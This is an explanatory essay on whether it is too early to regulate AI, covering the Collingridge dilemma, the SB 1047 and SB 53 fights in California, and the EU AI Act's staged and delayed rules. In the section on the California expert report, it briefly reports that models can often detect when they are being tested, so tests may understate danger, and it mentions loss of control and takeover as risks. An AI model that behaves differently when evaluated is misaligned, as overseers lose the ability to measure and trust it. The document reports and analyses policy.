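# Is it too early to regulate AI? The argument for waiting and the reply that the right moment never comes

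## The two claims and the Collingridge dilemma behind them

Governments have argued since the early 2020s about when, as well as how, to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The question became pressing after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and legislators in several countries began to focus on the firms that build such systems. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) observed that the underlying question with a new technology is "not whether to regulate, but when".

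The debate over whether it is too early to regulate AI has two main positions. The too-early argument is that nobody yet understands AI, or a given risk from it, well enough to regulate it well, so lawmakers should wait. The too-late reply is that by the time the evidence satisfies those who want to wait, effective regulation will no longer be possible. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The terms of the debate go back to a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy.

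### The argument for waiting

In 2023, the American technology investor Elad Gil wrote in *AI Regulation* that it was "too early" to regulate AI. ChatGPT had been available for about nine months and the more capable model GPT-4 for about six. Critics were already warning of misinformation, bias, cyberattacks, chemical weapons and human extinction. Gil answered that they had no tangible example of AI causing any of these much more often than people already did without it. He argued that lawmakers should let the technology mature and return to regulation later.

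Three grounds can support the advice to wait, and a person may accept one while rejecting the others. Gil relies mostly on the claim that the harms are unknown. Similarly, according to Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*, the economist John Cochrane would wait until there is experience of what AI does and what it costs. Delay may also do little harm at this stage. Robertson points out in *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope* that the market for a new product is usually small, so early rules have little harm to prevent.

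Someone who is sure that AI will do damage may still not know what law to write. RealClearBooks' *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023) took it as certain that AI laws were coming and that the first ones would be "fighting the last war". A disputed example is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in an interview that Robert Wiblin summarised, suspects it is the wrong tool because the law should apply to companies instead of models. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson gives the general worry scholarly support in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), which lists AI among the technologies that the public groups under one name despite wide differences in the activities and dangers involved. Rules written for everything under such a name tend to cover too much or too little.

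The remaining argument for waiting is that a bad early law is hard to undo. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns that mistakes in laws made now will "harden" into obstacles that outlast the technology the laws were meant for. It proposes limiting how long such laws stay in force. In *The regulator's puzzle*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2020) gives the example of AB5, a Californian law meant to turn Uber drivers into employees. By his account, it was so hasty that it accidentally outlawed freelance work in general. Gil adds that regulation protects the largest firms by raising the cost of entering a market, and that these firms then gain influence over the officials who supervise them. He blames that sort of regulation for the stagnation of American nuclear power.

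Gil supported export controls on advanced chipmaking technology and a system in which developers report failures and near misses to a regulator, so he did not oppose every rule. He also said governments should act once AI poses an "actual existential risk". Many advocates of waiting don't name such a condition for changing their minds. But this one is risky to wait for, because a society may not recover if it notices an existential risk late.

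### The reply

The Canadian blogger Nick Heer wrote the best-known short version of the too-late reply, *Managing 'A.I.' Risks*, in autumn 2023, the week President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. He was responding to two critics of the order. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had written that there were no AI products on the market and so no problems to regulate. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thought the order would benefit the leading companies. Heer found a "neat rhetorical trick" in both. They say it is too early to regulate a young industry, yet both acknowledge, when discussing privacy, that good rules are hard to write once an industry has grown. Thompson, for example, had described how hard it is to regulate companies with the lobbying power of Facebook and Google.

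Heer grants that the two points are compatible. Early rules can stunt an industry, and late ones favour whoever can afford to write them, but he thinks lateness is worse. In an earlier post, *The Best Time to Regulate A.I. Is Today*, he described how an industry's arguments change over time. The industry first says that its products are too new to regulate and that its own good practice will suffice. After explosive growth, it says that rules will destroy jobs. His examples were telemarketers, who claimed for years to police themselves before the American government set up its Do Not Call list, and data brokers, whom privacy law still barely restricts. The blog Birchtree, in *It's always too soon…or too late*, condensed Heer's point into the complaint that consumers get no protection either before or after an industry becomes massive.

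Heer has found a pattern of advocacy. People with an interest in avoiding rules will have an argument ready at every date, but the argument could still be correct at some of those dates. Sinofsky's persistence could support either point. In *Steven Sinofsky* (2026), a July 2026 discussion of AI policy with Jaffee and Puccini, he was still arguing that governments were rushing to regulate before they understood the technology. Gil had argued from both stages of the dilemma in a single post. He said that it was too early to regulate, but also that the genie was out of the bottle and that American rules would now only drive the work overseas, which is a claim that the drawbacks of control are already too great.

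Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the same reply as Heer but about graver dangers. He argues that the period when it is too early to act is followed immediately by the period when it is too late. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (Mowshowitz, 2024) opens with a grim joke that, after California's governor rejected the bill on frontier models, the effort was over until it revived or until humanity was finished. Heer expects late regulation to mean weak rules that lobbyists helped to draft, while Mowshowitz thinks it may mean that nobody is left in a position to regulate. Proving Heer's version would not prove Mowshowitz's, which needs different evidence.

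### Collingridge's dilemma and his way out

Collingridge worked at Aston University in Birmingham, and his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, drew largely on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the car. The Collingridge dilemma is his observation that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, and hard to change once they are known. The early difficulty is an information problem, because a technology's effects on its users cannot be studied before people use it. The later difficulty is a power problem, because by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes from the book.

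Entrenchment links the two problems. A technology or a law becomes entrenched when people and institutions come to depend on it, which makes it hard to change. The political theorist Langdon Winner described this in the same year as Collingridge. He argued that choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, so most of the original freedom to choose is gone once people have made their first commitments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies his argument to early hearings in the US Congress.

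In the AI debate, those who say "too early" rely on the dilemma's information problem, and those who say "too late" rely on its power problem. Both problems can exist at once, so proving one does not refute the other. Each side needs a further premise to reach a recommendation. Advocates of waiting must assume that governments will still be able to act once the evidence is available, while advocates of acting now must assume that a rule written with incomplete knowledge will do more good than harm.

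Laws also become hard to change, so advocates of waiting can appeal to the power problem too. Companies hire staff to comply with a statute, an agency expands to enforce it, and firms that have already paid to comply may come to like its effect on their smaller rivals. But how hard a rule is to undo depends a good deal on its form. Biden issued his executive order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

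Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite it constantly but seldom read on to his remedy, which was to stop trying to predict and to prefer decisions that people can correct. He wanted a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and he wanted society to keep several technical options open so that it never relied on one. He also favoured technologies in which a mistake takes little time to discover and fix, and leaves people not much worse off than the right choice would have. The warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, which companies train in enormous purpose-built data centres, shows several of these. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it in a day,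 though it loses that option once it publishes the model for anyone to download.

Collingridge's remedy applies to statutes too. A law with an expiry date, or one that lets a regulator adjust the details, is easier to change than a permanent and detailed code. Lawfare's advice to limit the duration of AI laws is in effect the same as Collingridge's, although it comes from the side that wants to wait. Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to decide whom a technology affects, or how those people could gain real influence over decisions when powerful firms oppose them.

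The dilemma should be kept separate from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it, though many writers treat them as one. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on governing frontier AI, treats the lag of institutions behind technology as an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the two separately, with slow law as an additional difficulty, and history supports that distinction. Cars developed over decades, slowly enough for any legislature to follow, but by Parson's account a scientist in Los Angeles traced smog to their exhaust only in the 1950s. In the European Union's competition case over Google Shopping, by contrast, regulators had a specific practice in view from the start, but the procedure was slow. Evans recounts that the case, which concerned conduct going back to 2004,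 began in 2010 and ended in 2017.

### A test with three dates

A small piece of arithmetic shows what the two sides actually disagree about. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let K be the date when lawmakers know enough to write a good rule. Let L be the lead time, the time from deciding that a rule is needed to the day it binds anyone. Let E be the date when entrenchment has made control too costly. If lawmakers wait for knowledge before they begin, the rule takes effect at K plus L, and waiting works only if

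K + L < E.

Suppose K falls at month 12, L is 24 months and E falls at month 30. The rule arrives at month 36, six months too late, even though lawmakers had all the knowledge they needed 18 months before they lost control. If the lead time were 6 months instead, the rule would arrive at month 18, a year before E.

| Case | K (month) | L (months) | Rule binds (month) | E (month) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
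| Wait, then legislate | 12 | 24 | 36 | 30 | 6 months late |
| Shorten the lead time | 12 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 12 months early |
| Learn sooner | 3 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 3 months early |
| Delay entrenchment | 12 | 24 | 36 | 42 | 6 months early |

The camps come closest to agreeing on the remedy of learning sooner. Gil's incident reports would help, as would a transparency law, which makes developers disclose safety practices, tests and incidents but does not set the safety standard itself. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, want a standardised and independently verified system for tracking the harms of AI. Such measures also take time to work, and somebody has to pass them before K, so even a policy of waiting for evidence may require an early law.

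Governments can shorten the lead time by preparing in advance. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing very high-impact AI, argues that the staff and institutions needed to govern well take a long time to build. In the table's first case, if a government starts that work at month 0, alongside the research, a rule could become binding at month 24, six months before E. Lawmakers can go further by passing a conditional rule, or if-then rule, which they adopt now but which takes effect only when a stated condition is met. The risk is that they must choose the condition while they still know little.

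Delaying entrenchment is the hardest of the three, because it usually means slowing the spread of something people want. It also interferes with learning. As Parson explains, the effects of a new technology become visible largely through wide use, which also builds up the interests that later resist control. Rapid deployment therefore brings both K and E forward, and which moves further depends on the risk.

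No one knows E beforehand either. *The date of AI Takeover*, an essay about the most extreme AI risks, defines the date that matters as the point of no return and argues that it could come years before the familiar milestones. Suppose, again only for illustration, that E is equally likely to fall any time between month 12 and month 36. A rule that binds at month 18 then has a 25 per cent chance of coming too late, and one that binds at month 30 has a 75 per cent chance. The inequality also doesn't show whether an early rule would be any good. If K plus L falls after E, the choice is between a rule written in ignorance and no effective rule, and a reasonable person could prefer no effective rule if the harm is mild and the statute would be hard to repeal.

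The claim that there is "never a right moment" is therefore an empirical claim about these dates, not a truth of logic, and for some technologies it has been false. Parson's review of several decades of risk control finds that societies did well where the mechanism of harm was familiar even though the product was new, and where a few competent organisations ran the whole system, as in civil aviation. In the early 1970s researchers halted the first experiments in recombining DNA until experts had assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Even late control often worked. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up, and Parson thinks regulation roughly kept pace after that, provided the environment can tolerate the delay. This record is less reassuring for AI than it might seem, because AI, like his difficult cases, is a general capability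 whose effects depend heavily on how people choose to use it.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that in complex systems the case for intervening may weaken even as evidence accumulates. These systems have many interacting parts, and a small failure in one can cascade into a large one. Their analogy is a pandemic, in which closing borders does most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a measure that is 50 per cent likely to be needed and would prevent 80 per cent of the harm has an expected benefit of 40 per cent of that harm. A year later officials may be 90 per cent sure the measure is needed, but if it can now prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, its expected benefit has dropped to 18 per cent. The analogy fits a failure that spreads by itself through connected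 systems, but not a biased hiring program, because a late ban on the program would still protect the next applicant.

By 2026 some writers thought it was already too late to regulate AI. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) contends that AI is too widely deployed to recall, and that strict regulation would mostly shut down its better uses, such as scientific research, while wasteful and malicious uses continued. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, insisted in September that it was not too late. These views may be compatible, because a government could lose the ability to restrict the general use of AI without unacceptable harm well before it loses the ability to govern how a few companies build frontier models.

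## California's SB 1047: the case for waiting and the replies

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Most of the companies that build the largest AI models have their headquarters in California, so a state law could reach nearly the whole industry. Mowshowitz recalled in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the bill had received little attention until a wave of objections spread across Twitter and Substack in a single week.

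The legislature amended the bill heavily over the summer. The final version covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* works through the text clause by clause. The bill required developers of covered models to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. They also had to be able to shut down every copy under their control. These requirements were meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from events such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer who failed to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, could be fined 10 per cent of the model's training cost for a first violation, but only after causing harm or an imminent risk of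 it.

According to Dean Ball, no publicly available model met the bill's thresholds in mid-2024. The bill therefore worked somewhat like a conditional rule, because its main duties would begin only when a company trained a larger model. But the condition was the size of the training run, whereas Ball wanted lawmakers to wait for evidence of danger.

### Ball's three beliefs

Ball made his case that summer in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that if lawmakers waited for clearer evidence of catastrophic risk, they could write a law for the most likely dangers instead of "stabbing in the dark". He thought the federal government was better suited to the job than California, and that the same evidence would probably push it to act. He also worried about the precedent of regulating a new technology on almost entirely speculative grounds. He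 said he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence came soon.

Supporters of the bill replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answered that it would be too late only if models leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, those models are uncontrolled, and governments remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap quite believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends less on the attacker's skill than on the value of the target, so a model that became moderately good at hacking could do great harm if it found a valuable, poorly defended target. Similarly, a model that could help make any bioweapon could probably help make a potent one, though Ball thought people underrated the laboratory work and equipment involved.

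Ball was more doubtful that anyone would lose control of such a model. He considered four separate ways it could happen.

- **The frontier model is open from the start.** A company would have to spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then give it away. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had led the field until then, although Meta's Mark Zuckerberg expected his open models to take the lead within about a year.
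- **A closed developer controls its model badly.** Ball pointed out that these companies can watch how customers use their models. OpenAI had cut off ByteDance for breaking its terms and had reported malicious use by Chinese, Russian and Iranian groups. He conceded that there were no good statistics on how quickly companies catch abuse.
- **Open developers copy the dangerous capability and release it.** Meta and Mistral, a French start-up, had investors and reputations to protect, and Meta had published detailed safety tests of its Llama 3.1 model.
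- **A malicious actor builds its own.** Terrorists would struggle to find the resources, and a hostile state would not fear a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

Ball didn't believe that government would be indifferent. During the pandemic, American governments had taken control of much of the economy and daily life within weeks. The Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, would in his view let the federal government seize a laboratory's computers and intellectual property. President Biden had already used it to require reports from frontier developers. California's legislature had also advanced SB 1047 considerably without any demonstration of catastrophic capability.

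### Putting numbers on the argument

Ball assigned no probabilities, but his argument amounts to multiplying them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a sudden leap is 0.6, the chance that the model is then uncontrolled is 0.5, and the chance that governments stay indifferent is 0.4. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.12, which fits Ball's view that the combination is possible but unlikely.

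Whether 0.12 is low enough to justify waiting depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the law, and Ball's three beliefs don't establish either. Suppose the law would cost $50 million and prevent a quarter of the harm. If the harm is $500 million, the law saves 0.12 × 0.25 × $500 million, or $15 million on average, so it isn't worth passing. If the harm is $100 billion, it saves $3 billion on average. The cost is just as uncertain, because Ball worried less about paperwork than about discouraging useful technology, and that loss could also run into billions.

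The conditions also affect one another. A sudden leap would give developers less time to prepare safeguards and officials less warning, so it should make both lost control and government failure more likely. Ball may be right that each of the four routes to an uncontrolled model is unlikely, but only one has to occur. If each had a 16 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent.

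The assumption that the government is indifferent is the weakest part of the argument, because the too-late reply doesn't need it. Even if legislators are worried, the law will be late if the lead time is too long.

| Assumption | Sudden leap | Model uncontrolled | No rule in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments must be indifferent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Governments need only be slow | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
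| A leap makes the other two likelier | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Slow governments and linked conditions | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.34 |

With these invented numbers, someone can accept Ball's evidence on every point and still estimate a risk two or three times as high, though that doesn't mean SB 1047 was a good bill.

The pandemic is good evidence that governments can move fast, but not that they would then write the precise law Ball hoped for. He himself observed that a government that feels threatened "tends to lash out aggressively". Using emergency powers to seize a laboratory also does nothing about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

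### Mowshowitz's defence and the dispute over enforcement

Mowshowitz defended the final bill as mainly a transparency law. The public would be able to see and criticise each developer's safety plan and test results, and later find out whether the company had kept to its plan. In his guide, he replied to the objection that it was too early to regulate by arguing that, because AI was improving exponentially, there were "only two ways to respond to an exponential: Too early, or too late". He wrote that the major laboratories expected human-level general AI within three to five years, which was only one to three product cycles.

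That is too strong as a general rule, since a law can arrive somewhat early and still be useful. But Mowshowitz also made a more careful argument. He agreed that it was too soon for many detailed, prescriptive rules because nobody knew enough to write them, so he wanted to start with disclosure. Without it, he argued, lawmakers would never learn enough to stop saying "too early", and they would eventually legislate in a hurry after some disaster. He warned those who hoped to avoid regulation by defeating this bill that "a crisis does not typically make good law." He also predicted that killing SB 1047 would probably not lead to a better bill later.

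His argument fits the disclosure rules better than the penalties. After late amendments, many of them along lines Anthropic had suggested, the state could fine a developer only once harm had occurred or was imminent. Mowshowitz acknowledged the objection that this could easily be too late, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release. He supported the weaker bill because he thought the government lacked visibility more than anything else.

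Ball made his best reply to Mowshowitz in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, when the two were arguing over an early draft of the bill. That draft covered any model that performed as well as one above the compute threshold. Ball expected ordinary start-ups to reach that level as computing became cheaper, so a law written for very large companies would eventually cover firms like Mistral, which then probably had fewer than 50 employees. On his reading, a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe would be committing perjury and could face four years in prison.

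Mowshowitz had accused critics of assuming that officials enforce every law to the letter. Ball answered that they often do, and cited the experience of people who had tried to build nuclear power stations in America. Where officials do use discretion, he argued, political pressures will influence how they use it. Agencies had spent two decades stretching old statutes to increase their power. Courts can narrow a bad law, but only through lawsuits that a young company may not survive.

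Legislators later removed the perjury clause, replaced the performance test with the $100 million threshold and dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models. In a reply to a later article by Ball and two co-authors, LawAI (2025) argued that the bill handled the risks they raised well, since very few start-ups have nine-figure computing budgets. The early draft had the faults that advocates of waiting expect from early laws, but critics found them, and legislators fixed several before the bill reached the governor. Ball's point about discretion still partly applied to the final bill, because a court, rather than a new agency, would have to decide what counted as reasonable care for a technology with few settled practices.

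### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that were only partly about timing (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he would not accept a solution that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill covered large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and left out smaller models that might prove just as dangerous.

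The two views about timing are consistent, since a forecast of where AI is going can come before any catastrophe. But Newsom did not say what the analysis would have to find, or by when, for him to sign a bill on frontier models. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener protested that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow. He suspected lobbying, worry about the industry or presidential ambition, and thought a broader bill would have had even less chance.

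The day after the veto, Ball called it wise in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, arguing that the bill tried to do too much at once. Its requirement that data centres verify their customers' identities, for example, had received hardly any debate. He suggested that supporters break the bill up and work on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately.

Newsom asked a group of experts for the missing analysis. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. It published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any particular bill, but it did address timing. It adopted the term "evidence dilemma" from an international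 scientific report on AI safety. This dilemma is close to Collingridge's, with more emphasis on sudden jumps in capability.

The group replied that policymakers should count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harms. It wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The comparison supports the group's principle but overstates how much is known about AI. Physicists can predict a nuclear explosion from well-tested theory, whereas the group itself describes the science of evaluating AI as immature.

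The historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues give are more useful. The internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student's program infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, but officials dealt only with the incident and did not fix the structural weaknesses. By the early 2000s, when businesses and the public depended on the network, those weaknesses were entrenched. With tobacco, there was strong evidence of harm in the 1950s, but the first American regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, came in 1966. Meanwhile the manufacturers paid for research that made the harm seem uncertain. A call for more evidence can therefore be a delaying tactic, although Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

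The group also described what had changed since the veto. Developers had built reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps and use more computing power to answer. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and the company said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had also found that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the danger. The group was unsure whether those who fear the most extreme risks were right, but thought the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if they were. It recommended policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of adverse events.

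Events in the same period gave some support to caution about the details of SB 1047. DeepSeek's R1 showed that the computation needed for a given level of performance was falling, which makes a fixed spending threshold a less reliable sign of danger. R1 also exposed a gap in Ball's reasoning about open developers. The American reputational pressures he had relied on in Meta's case have little influence over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published its model for anyone to download, though a California statute might not have had much more influence.

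### SB 53 and the value of the wait

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the experts' recommendations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it a "watered-down" successor and quoted Ball's estimate that it had a roughly 75 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of September 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, reported it as law in early October.

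SB 53 kept SB 1047's public safety reports, whistleblower protection and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the earlier bill's liability for harm that models cause, according to TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue had to comply with SB 53. That scope is closer than SB 1047's to Ball's preference for regulating companies instead of models.

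Legislators weakened the bill again in its final amendments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. By comparison, a first fine under SB 1047 would have been about $10 million for even the cheapest covered model. Another amendment limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That is an odd choice for a law meant to produce early evidence, because regulators often learn of dangers from near misses, before anyone is hurt.

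Ball supported SB 53 and called it a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. By then he had worked in the White House as lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan. In his September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he comes across as a sceptic of regulation who was impressed by the new abilities of reasoning models. He still believed that democratic government is meant to be mostly reactive, and that the state could take small steps but not yet ambitious ones. His view had changed, but less than it seems, because he had already favoured reporting requirements for frontier models in early 2024, and SB 53 contained two of the three pieces he had suggested the day after the veto.

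His forecast about governments did well. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, a little over two weeks before the veto. SB 53 became law about a year later and took effect in January 2026, so the time from new evidence to binding rule was roughly 16 months, within his range of 6 to 18. California's politicians were not indifferent. The delay also produced an expert report and a simpler bill, which Ball could support and Newsom would sign. Even without SB 1047, developers voluntarily published much of the evidence that the experts relied on.

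The wait is harder to justify. If officials knew so little in 2025 that disclosure was justified, the same was true in 2024, and under an earlier law they would have started collecting the information sooner. Whether SB 53 refutes Mowshowitz's prediction that no better bill would follow depends mostly on one's view of liability. The later bill is clearly better for someone who feared that lawsuits would drive out open models, but it lacks what mattered most to someone who wanted developers held liable for catastrophic negligence.

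The absence of a catastrophe between the two bills is also weak evidence that waiting was a good decision. Even if the chance of one had been 5 per cent a year, California would have got through the year safely 19 times out of 20.

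## The EU AI Act: a law written early

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the European Union (EU) already had an AI law in force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act is the main test of regulating early. Its rules for the newest technology took effect on schedule, but lawmakers postponed its rules for older uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

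### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into tiers of risk based on what people use them for, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still sets out these tiers. The law bans some uses, such as social scoring. Others, including hiring software, credit scoring and the safety components of products, are classed as high-risk and must meet detailed requirements. The rules for chatbots are lighter and require that people be told they are dealing with a machine. Most other software faces no new rules.

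A model like the one behind ChatGPT fits this scheme badly. It can draft a job application, mark an exam or write malicious code, and the company that trains it rarely knows what its customers will do with it. Member governments and the Parliament therefore added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by capability instead of use, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

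All providers of general-purpose AI models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. Lawmakers set the threshold for the most advanced models at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047.

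The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties took effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans applied from February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose AI from August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026. The general-purpose duties therefore applied 51 months after the Act was proposed, and another year passed before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

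Six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. The EU's threshold counts only the computation used in training, not what such a model spends on each answer. DeepSeek's R1 shows how much that can miss. DeepSeek reported that the underlying model uses 37 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each fragment of text, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. A standard estimate allows six operations per parameter per fragment:

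6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is a third of the threshold, yet the model rivalled o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. Training it to reason added to the total, though probably not enough to triple it. The Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

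### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose AI models in broad terms and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts began drafting the Code in autumn 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

The experts wrote the Code after o1 appeared, so they could take reasoning models into account. Its safety chapter calls for companies to test a model with methods that bring out its full abilities, which matters when those abilities depend on how long the model works on a problem. Signatories also commit to reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

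Experts can revise a code more easily than legislators can amend a statute, so this arrangement is close to what Collingridge recommended. It is also weaker, because companies can choose whether to sign. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

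### Those who wanted to wait

In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to keep the Act from imposing binding rules on general-purpose models, which many people then called foundation models. In a joint paper, they opposed untested norms and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Their objection to untested norms was an argument that it was too early to regulate. But they also held that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, and that objection doesn't depend on how much evidence is available. France and Germany also had their own developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

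The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules. Defenders of the chapter argued that if the law covered only applications, small European firms building on an American model would be responsible for faults that only the model's developer could find or fix. The compromise kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but applied the more demanding ones only to the most capable.

In the next campaign, in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and they had a point about the Code, which the Commission had still not published. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on European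 competitiveness, said the EU should delay the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks. On 19 November the Commission set out a plan to postpone them in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had already attacked the wider package of digital reforms that included the plan, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Because of the delay, someone rejected by a biased hiring program in the summer of 2027 will get no help from duties that begin that December.

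### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The table combines the new law's dates with the original ones in Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

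| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where firms try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
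| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official reasons were mostly that the standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard, an officially recognised technical specification, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without standards, it must work out for itself what a broad requirement means in practice. European Parliament Research records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. National governments were also slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. According to the Regulation's preamble, these delays made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

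Competitiveness was also a motive. In the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, the Cypriot minister speaking for the member governments called the change a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

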